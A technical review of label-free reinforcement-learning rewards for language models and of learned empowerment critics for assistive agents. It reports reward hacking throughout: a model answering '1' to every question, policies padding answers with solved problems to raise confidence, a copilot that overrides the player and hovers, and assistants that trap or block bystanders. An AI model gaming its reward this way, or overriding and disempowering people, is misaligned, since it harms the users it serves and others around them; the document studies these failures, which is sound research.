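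Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 updates. The accuracy of a single answer on MATH-500 rose by 23.7 percentage points with majority votes and 26.2 with true answers. The accuracy of the most common of 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority votes and to 84.5% with true answers. Most of the benefit of majority votes therefore came from the model giving its usual answer more often on the first try. Wilson and colleagues used only a Qwen model in these training runs, and they note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

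### The same answer to every question

Shafayat and colleagues' third training set, DAPO, has 17,398 competition problems. Accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 updates, at roughly three quarters of what training with an answer key eventually achieved. It then collapsed, and the reward jumped at the same time.

After 1,200 updates, the model answered every question with a few incoherent tokens and a final answer of 1. When asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage" and then 1. The correct answer is 8. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving the same answer to every question earns the highest possible reward. Taking more votes would not help, because they would be unanimous.

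*Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a milder collapse, in which a model trained by majority vote adds a consistent wrong answer at the end but leaves most of its reasoning intact. The model's scores on code and general knowledge hardly change. Confidence rewards harm performance on other tasks more, because they concentrate probability on a small set of tokens. The incoherent text in Shafayat and colleagues' examples shows that majority voting can also destroy the reasoning if training continues long enough.

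*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five internal rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with settings tuned separately for each. All five helped at first and then failed in different ways.

| Reward | What it measures | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Average distance from equal token probabilities | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Majority vote | Agreement with the most common answer | Accuracy declined slowly |
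| Probability | Product of all token probabilities | Answers became too short |
| Average log-probability | Mean log-probability of the chosen tokens | Text became repetitive |
| Negative entropy | Mean certainty about each token | Text became repetitive |

The formulas explain the last three failures. If every token has a probability of 0.99, an answer of ten tokens has a probability of 0.90 and one of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.37, so short answers get a higher reward. If the reward is averaged over tokens, a model can raise it by adding tokens that are very easy to predict, such as those in a phrase it has just repeated several times.

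### Frozen and changing scorers

Zhao and colleagues compared two ways of calculating self-certainty during training. In one run, a frozen copy of the starting model scored every answer. In the other, the current policy did the scoring, so the scorer changed with each update.

With the frozen scorer, the policy began adding a second, already solved problem to the end of its answers after about 100 updates. Answers became much longer, and accuracy on the validation problems collapsed. This exploit probably worked because the added text was easy to predict. If an answer has 300 tokens with an average self-certainty of 10, adding 300 tokens with an average of 20 raises the reward from 10 to 15 without improving the answer.

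Training with the changing scorer remained stable, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer along with the policy prevents this kind of exploit. Frozen classifiers in robotics failed similarly. But unlike an imitator's discriminator, a changing confidence scorer does not train on exploits as negative examples. If the policy often adds solved problems, the scorer should become more confident in them.

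Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues casts doubt on the conclusion. When they used a 7-billion-parameter model and kept the changing scorer, the model solved the given problem and then went on to an unrelated one. It did this even before training, and training made the behavior more common. They stopped the behavior with a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more answers per question. A changing scorer may therefore help, but it is not enough by itself. Their main runs were also short, at 58 updates for the smaller models and 117 for the larger ones.

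Zhao and colleagues normally used self-certainty only to choose among sampled answers. When they instead adjusted the weights directly to raise it, accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed. Because the policy and the scorer share weights, direct training can increase confidence without improving the answers.

Freezing had the opposite effect with majority votes. Shafayat and colleagues stored the starting model's majority answer to each question and trained on those answers. Training was much more stable than with votes that changed during training, and accuracy was comparable. A frozen confidence scorer will score any text the policy writes, including text unlike anything the starting model would have produced. With stored answers, the policy can earn the reward only by matching the answer stored for each question, which it cannot change to an easier one. Some stored answers are wrong, but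 the errors differ between questions, so they don't push the policy towards a single answer.

Stored answers may slow learning. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from a frozen model were nearly as accurate as current votes but produced far less of the update that true answers would have caused.

### How long the gains last

He et al. varied the settings for each reward, including the learning batch size and the number of answers per question. The settings affected when training failed, but nearly all of them eventually led to a decline. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the DAPO dataset.

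The starting model also made a large difference. With majority voting on DAPO, the accuracy of the rewards fell to almost zero within 40 updates for Llama-3.1-8B and within 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. It stayed above 80% throughout for a version of the Qwen model that had already been trained on another model's reasoning. Under deliberately harsh settings, seven models lasted between 14 and 195 updates before failing, and those that lasted longer also tended to gain more from training with correct answers. He et al. propose using the number of updates before failure as a test of which models are worth training, because it takes little compute. They say the test doesn't need correct answers, but they define failure by comparing the rewards with correct answers.

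In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) also found that Qwen models could learn from weak rewards in mathematics and science, while Llama models failed. The Llama models reached high rewards sooner, but often through reasoning that did not support their answers. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 on written-out reasoning before reinforcement learning fixed this, especially after extra pre-training on mathematics, but fine-tuning on final solutions alone did not.

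He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 updates on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer and failed with 512 or more. Training on a set of 32 improved performance on other problems even when almost all the majority votes on that set were wrong.

### Why more questions can cause collapse

According to a proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), training a model on a single question with majority voting drives the probability of its leading answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is correct. He et al. found nearly the same effect when they used a confidence reward to train a model on 25 problems, one at a time. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference. This effect explains why wrong answers persist, but not why a model would give the same answer to every question.

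Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the collapse using a simplified model with N questions, each with two possible answers. For question i, z_i is the log-odds of one answer, and p is the corresponding probability. Part of z_i is specific to the question, and part comes from a weight that all questions share, such as a general preference for one answer. With three votes per question, training changes z_i on average by

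dz_i/dt = (η/N)·F(z_i) + η·λ²·⟨F⟩, with F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Here η is the learning rate, λ measures how strongly the shared weight affects each question, and ⟨F⟩ is the average of F over all questions. The first term moves each question towards its own leading answer, while the second moves every question towards the same answer.

If half the questions lean each way, ⟨F⟩ is zero and the shared weight doesn't change. Random sampling soon creates a slight imbalance, which grows as long as most questions are undecided, with p between about 0.21 and 0.79. Questions take longer to settle when N is large, because each one gets only 1/N of the training. The imbalance grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N, so with ten times as many questions it has ten times as long to grow. If the imbalance becomes large enough before the questions settle, they all end up with the same answer.

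In Ding's simulations, the number of questions needed for collapse ranged from 60 to 8,740, depending mainly on λ and the model's initial confidence. The range includes He and colleagues' threshold, but this only weakly supports the theory because Ding did not measure λ in a large language model.

Experiments on a small network provide better evidence. Ding trained it by majority vote to decide whether three digits added up to more than three others. A version without the shared component never collapsed, and adding the component back caused collapse. The theory predicted individual outcomes less reliably. One network started out so confident that, according to the theory, it should not have collapsed, but it did in 17 of 42 runs.

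This account also helps reconcile two findings about wrong votes. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that majority votes became steadily less accurate before a model collapsed, and that training became stable when the researchers left out the wrong votes. Wilson and colleagues found that wrong votes mostly cancelled out, but they measured only the first 20 updates. Over nine of those updates, the errors were already adding up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Wrong votes stop cancelling out if a growing preference for one answer makes them wrong in the same way.

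### Ways to keep the gains

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, with their true answers, and stopped training when accuracy on those problems peaked. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at almost the same point. This method requires only a small answer key, but the model misses any improvement that longer training with true answers would bring.

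Easier questions also delayed the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the third of DAPO where the model's votes agreed most, which they could select without an answer key. After three passes, accuracy had not collapsed and was comparable to training on all of DAPO with true answers. The set had about 5,800 problems, far more than the 512 that caused collapse in He and colleagues' experiments, so the number of questions alone does not determine whether accuracy collapses. Ding's theory predicts the delay with easier questions, since a shared preference less easily sways the vote when one answer is a clear favourite.

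Ding also tried rewarding the small network for giving a balanced mix of answers across questions. The network stopped giving the same answer every time, but its balanced answers followed a pattern unrelated to the task, and its accuracy still fell to chance.

Another option is to have the model check its own answers. He and colleagues tested this on puzzles that ask for an arithmetic expression equal to a given number, which is hard to find but easy to check. The model judged its solutions in response to a separate prompt, and its verdict served as the reward. The verdicts became less accurate around the 200th update, as the policy began to exploit them, but then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. For one model that had already been trained to follow instructions, that share rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. The method depends on answers being easy to check,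 and a model without instruction training succeeded with only one of two checking prompts.

Confidence rewards can also be combined with checked answers, but the results depend on how this is done. Zhao and colleagues first weighted self-certainty and the answer key equally, and Qwen2.5-3B scored 63.2% on MATH500, slightly below the 63.6% it reached with the key alone. They then trained it for one pass on self-certainty and a second on the answer key, and it scored 67.2%, compared with 64.4% after two passes on the key. The difference is only 14 of the test's 500 problems, so the experiment needs repeating, but the result suggests that confidence may be more useful as preparation for training on checked answers than as a replacement for them.

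## Learned estimates of empowerment and the assistants trained on them

Empowerment takes far more work to compute than a language model's confidence, which a program can read directly from the model's output probabilities. Empowerment is the most information an agent could send through its actions into the states that follow, so computing it requires knowing where every sequence of actions leads and finding the mix of sequences that carries the most information. The standard exact method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, goes through all the sequences and states. An agent with five actions has 3,125 possible sequences over five steps, and each further step multiplies that number by five. For anything larger than a small maze, researchers therefore use estimates, most of which come from neural networks that can be wrong.

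### The variational method

The critic that Mohamed and Rezende built in 2015 rests on the variational lower bound and has three learned parts:

1. The source distribution ω(a|s) assigns a probability to every sequence a of K actions that the agent could take from state s.
2. The inverse model q(a|s,s′) guesses from the first state s and the last state s′ which sequence the agent took.
3. The state-value network ψ(s) outputs the empowerment estimate for a state directly, so the agent doesn't have to try out sequences each time it needs one.

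The inverse model trains on past experience, learning to give a high probability to the sequence the agent really took. Once the inverse model is fixed, the best source distribution has an explicit form:

ω(a|s) = exp(β·u(s,a))/Z(s), with u(s,a) = E[log q(a|s,s′)]

E averages over the states that a might lead to, and Z(s) is the sum of exp(β·u) over all sequences. A sequence gets a higher probability if the inverse model can identify it from its result. The parameter β controls how much weight the source's entropy gets. At β = 1, the formula maximises the ordinary bound, and the empowerment estimate is log Z(s).

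In the corner cell of the earlier grid example, three of the agent's five actions leave it in place. After training on random actions, the inverse model uses the cell where the agent ends up to assign probability 1 to each of the two actions that move it and 1/3 to each of the other three. Z is then 1 + 1 + 3 × 1/3 = 3, and log₂ 3 is 1.58 bits, the exact empowerment of the corner.

For long sequences this sum has too many terms. Mohamed and Rezende therefore trained ψ together with a network h that approximates the source distribution, minimising

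(β·log q(a|s,s′) − log h(a|s) − ψ(s))²

and used ψ(s)/β as the estimate.

This last step loses the lower-bound guarantee, because ψ is the output of a regression and can err in either direction. Suppose a state offers two actions and the inverse model identifies both perfectly, so the true empowerment is 0.69 nats. If h still gives the action in the latest sample a probability of only 0.1, the regression target for ψ at β = 1 is −ln 0.1, or 2.30 nats. More training would correct h only in states that appear in the data. The inverse model can also fail to identify actions whose effects are rare in its training data, which lowers the estimate. When all actions are identifiable, the estimate is proportional to 1/β, so a β below 1 makes it too high even if every network fits its data perfectly.

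### Comparisons with more exact values

Mohamed and Rezende checked their critic in worlds with at most 400 states, where computing exact empowerment with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm is still practical. The critic's only input was 20-by-20-pixel images, and it estimated empowerment over five steps. Its empowerment maps peaked in the same places as the exact maps, for example near the doors between two rooms. In the two-room world, the estimates had a correlation of 1.00 with the exact values, but R², which measures how closely they fit those values, was 0.90. This can happen when estimates have the correct pattern but are shifted or stretched.

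A shift would not change their agents' choices, because the agents took the action leading to the state with the highest estimate. The agents also learned to wall off flowing lava and to escape a predator, although these larger worlds had no exact values to compare the estimates with.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, found larger errors on a control task. They compared the 2015 critic, a 2019 variational critic by Maximilian Karl and colleagues, and the networks from the skill-discovery methods DIAYN and DADS with a method of their own. Theirs learns a matrix G(s) that predicts the final state from a sequence of actions:

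final state = G(s)·a + noise

If the noise follows a bell curve, a known formula gives the capacity of such a channel:

E(s) = max ½·Σ log(1 + σᵢpᵢ)

Here σᵢ measures how strongly actions in direction i affect the final state, and pᵢ is the share of a fixed total action strength that goes in that direction. The program finds the best shares with a simple search, without an inverse model or a source network. For complicated systems, additional networks convert states and actions into a form where the linear equation roughly holds.

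In a simple world where a ball moves inside a box, every method produced the correct map, with high empowerment in the middle and low empowerment near the walls. On a pendulum, only the new method and the 2019 critic produced maps similar to the reference solution. An upright pendulum has the highest empowerment, because gravity helps a small push carry it to many other positions. When the methods received images instead of angles and speeds, the 2015 critic failed to give the upright position a high value.

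In the main pendulum experiment, the 2019 critic's map also looked roughly correct, but only policies trained with the new method consistently learned to balance the pendulum upright. The new method's average estimates varied less across ten training runs than those of the other methods.

The comparison has two weaknesses as evidence about variational critics. The researchers derived the reference solution from the pendulum's equations, but they used the same linear approximation as in their own method, over three steps. This may have favoured their method. They also rescaled the maps before comparing them, so the maps show errors of shape but not whether a critic's values were too high overall.

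### A classifier and a forward model

Kumar (2018), in *Empowerment-driven Exploration using Mutual Information Estimation*, used MINE, one of the estimators with no guarantee in either direction. A classifier outputs a score T for an action and the state that might follow it. It learns to give high scores to pairs that occurred together and low scores to pairs in which the state and the action have nothing to do with each other. The estimate is

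E_together[T] − log E_separate[exp(T)]

To produce the unrelated pairs, Kumar trained a forward model, which predicts the next state from the current one, and averaged over actions. Each state was a short list of numbers that a fixed random network computed from the screen. Kumar used the estimate as a bonus for an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge. The agent consistently left the first room and earned points, while the same agent without the bonus earned none.

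The forward model adds an error of its own. If the classifier compares real next states with states from an imperfect model, a perfect classifier measures

I(A;S′|s) + KL(p‖m)

where p is the true distribution of next states and m is the forward model's. The second term has nothing to do with the agent's control. It is large wherever the model predicts badly, so part of the bonus may reward surprise, as a curiosity bonus does. Kumar's result therefore shows that the bonus helps exploration, but it is weak evidence that empowerment was the reason. Kumar did not compare the estimates with exact values.

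Estimating the second term of MINE's formula from a small batch causes a further problem. Suppose that 1,000 equally likely action sequences each lead to a different state, so the true mutual information is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. A good classifier might give matching pairs a score of 6.9 and all others −5. With unlimited data, the formula gives the right answer. But only one unrelated pair in 1,000 matches by chance, so a batch of 64 such pairs usually contains no match. The second term is then −5, and subtracting it gives an estimate of 11.9 nats. When the batch contains one match, the estimate falls to about 4.2. The average over many batches is 11.4 nats, far above the true value, even though the classifier is nearly perfect.

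Kumar also used batches of 64, but with a much smaller range of actions. The game has only 18, so most batches would have contained chance matches. Because the estimate also covered only one step, the true value could never exceed ln 18, or 2.9 nats, and any higher estimate must be wrong.

### Contrastive estimates and their ceiling

Recent assistants use contrastive estimates, which come from a matching task. The program takes a batch of N pairs, each with an action and a state that followed it. For each action, a network scores all N states, and training raises the share of the total that goes to the right one. If that share is pᵢ for pair i, the estimate of mutual information is

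log N + average of log pᵢ

No share can exceed 1, so the estimate cannot exceed log N, however much information the actions carry. With 256 pairs, the ceiling is 5.5 nats. If an agent can reach 1,000 places from one state and 3,125 from another, with all places equally likely, the true values are 6.9 and 8.0 nats. A perfect network's estimates would average about 5.4 and 5.5 nats, so a policy trained on them would get almost no extra reward for choosing the second state.

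The ceiling grows only with the logarithm of the batch size, which is consistent with the exponential sample requirement from *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. An agent with five actions and a horizon of 12 steps could have up to 19.3 nats of empowerment. Raising the ceiling that high would take a batch of about 244 million pairs, which is the number of possible action sequences.

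The ceiling does not apply to the reward in Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which trains an assistant on contrastive scores. One network, φ, scores possible future states given the present state and the actions of both the person and the assistant. Another, φ′, does the same without knowing the person's action. A third, ψ, describes the future state g. The assistant's reward is the difference between the scores:

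r = (φ(s,a_R,a_H) − φ′(s,a_R))·ψ(g)

where a_R is the assistant's action and a_H the person's. The reward is high when knowing what the person did makes the actual future much easier to predict. Perfect networks would make its average equal to the mutual information between the person's action and the future state, apart from a constant. With imperfect networks, and again leaving out the constant, the average is

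I − (error of φ) + (error of φ′)

with each error measured as a KL divergence from the true probabilities. Errors in φ lower the reward and errors in φ′ raise it, so the reward is not a lower bound. Suppose the person's action makes no difference, φ gives the actual future its correct probability, and φ′ gives it half of that. The assistant then receives 0.69 nats for control that the person doesn't have. Many situations are hard for both networks, and there the errors should largely cancel out.

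### Rewarding a spread of outcomes

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) built the first assistant in this line of work. They wanted it to help people without guessing their goals, because a wrong guess can make the help harmful. They added the person's estimated empowerment, weighted by c, to the assistant's ordinary reward, and did not use a learned critic.

They tested the idea in a grid where heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person who was trying to reach a goal. The assistant could move the blocks but not see the goal. In this small world, the program could estimate empowerment by simulating 1,000 random sequences and taking the logarithm of the number of different outcomes. They compared this assistant with others that inferred the goal from the person's movements. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal, with the average number of steps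 in successful trials in brackets.

| Assistant | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
|---|---:|---:|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal, with every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
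| Maximises the faster proxy described below | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no further clue. An assistant maximising empowerment would move that block, since it limits where the person can go. However, the route to the goal was slower.

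Counting outcomes does not work when positions are continuous, because almost every simulation ends somewhere different. Du and colleagues replaced the count with a proxy. The program simulates several sequences of random actions from the current state and uses the variance of the final states as the bonus.

The variance proxy cannot distinguish results the person chose from results of chance because, unlike empowerment, it does not subtract the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. If a person can step one metre left or right, the variance of their position is 1. If a moving floor instead carries them two metres left or right at random, whatever they do, the variance is 4, even though they have no control. Du and colleagues say that the proxy assumes equal noise everywhere and actions whose effects are large compared with the noise. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *AvE*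 (2020), a reviewer asked about a wheelchair that could use a pedestrian crossing or cross among the traffic. Traffic makes the outcome less certain, so the proxy could favour the dangerous route.

The published pseudocode may contain another fault. As Du and colleagues write it, the program joins all the final states into one list of numbers and takes the variance of that list. If every simulation ended at horizontal position 0 and height 1, the list would be 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, with a variance of 0.25, even though the outcome never changed. A program that followed the pseudocode literally would reward a difference between height and horizontal position as well as variety among the final states.

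### A copilot that would not land

Du and colleagues used the proxy in Lunar Lander, a game in which a player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A learned copilot could override the player's controls. It was rewarded for landing at the right place but could not see where that was, only the player's last 20 actions. The researchers first trained copilots with four flawed simulated pilots. The table gives the best landing rates.

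| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without the bonus | Copilot with the bonus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Does nothing | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Steers sideways but never uses the main thruster | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each copilot. They landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the bonus and 17% without it, a clear difference for a study of this size. The copilot with the bonus kept the craft slow and steady. Players also rated their control higher with the bonus, at 4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions.

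The researchers tried values of the weight c from 0.00001 to 10 and found that 0.001 worked best. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, sometimes preventing the landing. The same NeurIPS reviewer had asked whether the proxy would reward hovering, since simulations that begin close to the landing site tend to end in the same place.

The objective itself probably causes much of the hovering. A craft that has landed can reach few other positions, so even a perfect estimate of empowerment would favour staying in the air. The proxy may have made the problem worse, particularly if the program joined heights and horizontal positions in one list. Training a copilot with an exact estimate, at several empowerment weights, would show how much of the hovering remains.

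### An assistant with a learned critic

Myers and colleagues trained their assistant by trial and error on the contrastive reward described above. They call the quantity "effective empowerment", which is Belikov's on-policy empowerment applied to a person. It is the mutual information between the person's action and a future state, given how the person and the assistant currently behave, summed over time with later steps weighted less.

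Using the person's actual behaviour makes the quantity easier to estimate, because the program doesn't have to search for the best action distribution. It also changes what the assistant is rewarded for. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the person's actions, so a person who always takes the same action in a given situation has zero effective empowerment there, even if they have many options that the original definition of empowerment would count.

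The researchers support their objective with a theorem. It assumes that the person might want any outcome, with none favoured in advance, and usually picks better actions over worse ones. Over a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment then guarantees that the person's average reward is above a certain level. But in the proof's long-horizon limit, an action carries information about where the person ends up only because it reveals the goal that determines where they go. Similarly, someone who picks up an umbrella will probably soon be outside, but picking it up does not cause them to go out. The effective empowerment in the theorem therefore measures predictability as well as control.

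In the grid with two blocks, the new assistant eventually did about as well as the *AvE* assistant, but learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks, it did much better, while the *AvE* assistant did worse than one acting at random. The researchers also tested the new assistant in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The assistant's partner was a network trained to copy recorded human play. The table gives average scores.

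| Kitchen | Contrastive critic | Reward inference | *AvE* proxy | Random assistant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant learned to wait until its partner put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot, even when a different pot was nearly full. The researchers explain that this increases the effect of the partner's action.

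The *AvE* assistant scored only 5.1 in Cramped Room, where a random assistant scored 69.3. Myers and colleagues attribute the poor results of *AvE* to its difficulty with complex environments. If the proxy had merely given no guidance, the assistant should have scored closer to the random one, so it probably learned to do something harmful, such as blocking the way. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether the proxy rewarded that behaviour because of noise, or whether a more accurate estimate of empowerment would have rewarded it too.

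An assistant that took whichever action had the highest immediate reward did far worse than one that also valued later rewards. The researchers have not tested the method with real people, whose actions may be harder to observe. They also warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations could engage in reward hacking, though they report no case of it. The objective itself is also a concern because people sometimes choose to have fewer options. For example, a family that has a child gives up many possible holidays, and the researchers do not want an assistant to interfere with that choice.

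### Bystanders who lose control

An assistant that succeeds in empowering its user can still harm someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put three agents in a 5-by-5 grid: a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The assistant learned by trial and error to maximise the user's effective empowerment over three steps. Its reward did not include the bystander's empowerment.

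The researchers counted a bystander as disempowered if its total empowerment was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability and compared the empowerment objective with goal inference.

| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered, empowerment objective | Bystander disempowered, goal inference |
|---|---:|---:|
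| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants pushed a box towards the bystander's goal, could not pull it back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Others arranged the boxes into a narrow passage and stayed in it. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because the user had no reason to go to that corner.

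The ability to freeze the bystander had opposite effects under the two objectives. Yang and colleagues suggest that goal inference treated the bystander's movements as interference, which freezing removed. Their empowerment estimate assumed that the bystander would move at random, so the assistant already allowed for those movements and gained little by stopping them. A detail in the empowerment estimate can therefore change how an assistant treats other people.

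Under the researchers' definition, these rates count any loss, however small. Rates below 50% mean that most bystanders did at least as well as with the random assistant. The comparison is lenient in the last condition, because a random assistant will sometimes freeze the bystander too.

This fault is in the objective. Yang and colleagues estimated empowerment by simulating the grid, not with a learned critic, and a more accurate estimate of the user's empowerment would still leave out the bystander. They also prove that an assistant will disempower the bystander if it chooses actions that help the user at the bystander's expense often enough to outweigh any gains elsewhere. An assistant that instead maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment improved the bystander's position in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed it, and made no significant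 difference in the rest, but the user earned less reward.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to assistants that suggest code as a person types. These assistants often write a long passage that starts well but then makes a wrong assumption, which the person has to find and fix. The researchers wanted an assistant that completes the obvious parts and leaves the decisions to the person.

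Their method uses another limit on mutual information:

I(next token; later text) ≤ H(next token)

If a language model can easily predict what the person will type next, the entropy of that text is low. Typing it gives the person little control over the rest of the program, so the assistant can write it instead. To make training examples, the method takes an existing program, cuts it at a random point and finds the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92 and 0.60. The total probability is 0.83 for the first four tokens and 0.50 for all five, so the assistant learns to write four tokens and stop.

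Low entropy guarantees low empowerment, but a choice can have high entropy without mattering. For example, a variable's name may be hard to predict but make no difference to what the program does. The assistant would stop before the name just as it would before an important decision.

The researchers trained assistants on 4,138 programming questions, each with an attempted solution by the language model Gemma-3-27B-it. They tested the assistants on 554 other problems, with the same model playing the human programmer. With a threshold of about 0.80, an assistant based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct led to more than twice the share of problems solved with the strongest alternative. Using Gemma for both the training data and the tests could have helped the method, but it also did best when a Llama model played the human.

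Eighteen people compared the assistant with an untrained version limited to 20 tokens per suggestion, and 78% of them said they would rather use the trained one. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained version's, and later deleted less of the text they had accepted from it. The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained version, and its suggestions were roughly half as long. People may have preferred it simply because it interrupted them less. The study also used a much lower threshold than the simulations, about 0.06, which the researchers chose after a pilot. This allowed the assistant to write far less predictable text.

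This assistant provides no evidence about exploits, because it never tried out different behaviours and received higher rewards for some of them. It learned by copying text that a fixed language model had selected before training began.

### Where an exploit could have appeared

None of these studies reports a policy that exploited the errors of a learned empowerment critic, but few of them gave a policy much opportunity to. The assistants in *AvE* and in Yang and colleagues' grid trained on simulated outcomes. Mohamed and Rezende's agents looked only one step ahead, which limits how far they could travel towards a state with a mistaken value. The only assistant trained by trial and error against a learned critic was Myers and colleagues'. Its estimated mutual information soon became positive and stayed so, and it scored well on its tasks. These results make a severe exploit unlikely in those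 environments, but the assistant could still have earned part of its reward from errors in φ′.

The pendulum experiments by Zhao, Lu and colleagues are more likely to include a policy that exploited a blind spot. Policies trained on the variational critics often failed to balance the pendulum, possibly because they settled where the critic's values were too high. The estimates might equally have been too unstable to learn from. The researchers measured how far the pendulum was from upright, which does not distinguish the two explanations.

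The pendulum would also suit a direct test, because its empowerment is known to a good approximation. A researcher could record the critic's estimate and the reference value for every state the policy visits during training. If the estimate rose while the reference value stayed level or fell, the policy would be exploiting the critic. Repeating the run with a critic trained on many more states would show whether the exploit disappears.

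## Which exploits would carry over to an empowerment critic

An assistant could learn by trial and error, with a learned estimate of one person's empowerment as its reward. The exploits described so far involved other rewards, and each would carry over only if the formula for empowerment, or the way a network estimates it, has the same weakness.

### Noise cancels in an exact measure

Mutual information is symmetric, so the information that a person's action A carries about the next state S′ is also

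I(A;S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A)

Suppose the person picks one of two doors with equal probability while a television shows one of 32 images at random. The door contributes 1 bit to H(S′) and the image 5 bits, for a total of 6. The action determines the door but not the image, so H(S′|A) is 5 bits. The difference is 1 bit, the same as without the television. Randomness that is independent of the person's actions and their effects adds equally to both terms, so it doesn't increase the reward.

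Giving the person a remote control changes little. If pressing a button brings up a random image and doing nothing leaves the old one, one can tell from the screen at most whether the person pressed. Empowerment is therefore at most 0.90 bits, slightly less than 1 because the random image is sometimes the old one. A curious agent with an ideal predictor would get a reward of 5 bits for the same press.

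*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) proves, more generally, that agents maximising their own empowerment have optimal policies that ignore features irrelevant to control, such as the colour of a maze's walls. The proof assumes a discriminator that outputs the true probabilities, so the result may not hold for a critic still in training.

A proxy that leaves out the second term of the formula, like the variance bonus of Du and colleagues, rewards noise. If such a proxy measured entropy, it would score the room at 6 bits with the television and 1 bit without it, so an assistant could increase its reward by moving the person towards the screen.

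Noise can also mislead a critic that uses the right formula. Static makes every frame unique, so a large network can memorise which action came before each stored frame. If the person chooses among eight equally likely actions that have no effect on the static, the true mutual information is zero, but a critic that has memorised the frames would still give a reward of 3 bits per step on those frames. The robot arm's discriminator memorised block positions in much the same way. Calculating rewards only on data the critic has not trained on would prevent this kind of error. The algorithm in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* stores each trajectory and updates the critic before the assistant, so both updates may well use the same data.

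### A keypad is worth more than a choice of doors

Even an exact measure of empowerment rewards trivial control. Consider a keypad with 256 keys. Each key lights a different pattern on a small panel and does nothing else. A person who can press any key has log₂ 256, or 8 bits, of empowerment. A person who can choose between two doors has 1 bit, even if the choice decides where that person will live. An assistant that can either unlock the second door or provide the keypad would get more reward for providing the keypad, even from a perfect critic.

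With a longer horizon, the doors can add more empowerment than the keypad, but only if they lead to more than 256 distinguishable places within that horizon. But a panel that displays the last four presses can show 256⁴ combinations, which is 32 bits. If the keypad is fixed to a wall, the critic rewards the assistant for keeping the person nearby, whereas a portable keypad adds 8 bits in every room and so doesn't favor any of them.

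Three theorems help explain when empowerment is useful. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that learns a set of skills and later receives a random reward function. The world has finitely many states, and they draw each state's reward independently, without favouring any state in advance. The best skill then earns an average reward, in the theorem's units, of at least about half the mutual information in nats. Under that assumption, the keypad's high score is justified, because the person is as likely to want a particular pattern as a particular place.

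People want some states more than others. For rewards like this, Ji, Levine and colleagues prove that mutual information can be arbitrarily large while the benefit is arbitrarily close to zero. In continuous worlds, any number of distinguishable skills can end very close together. Empowerment can then grow without limit, but a reward that varies smoothly with position is almost the same for every skill. These are existence proofs, so they don't show how often such worlds occur in practice.

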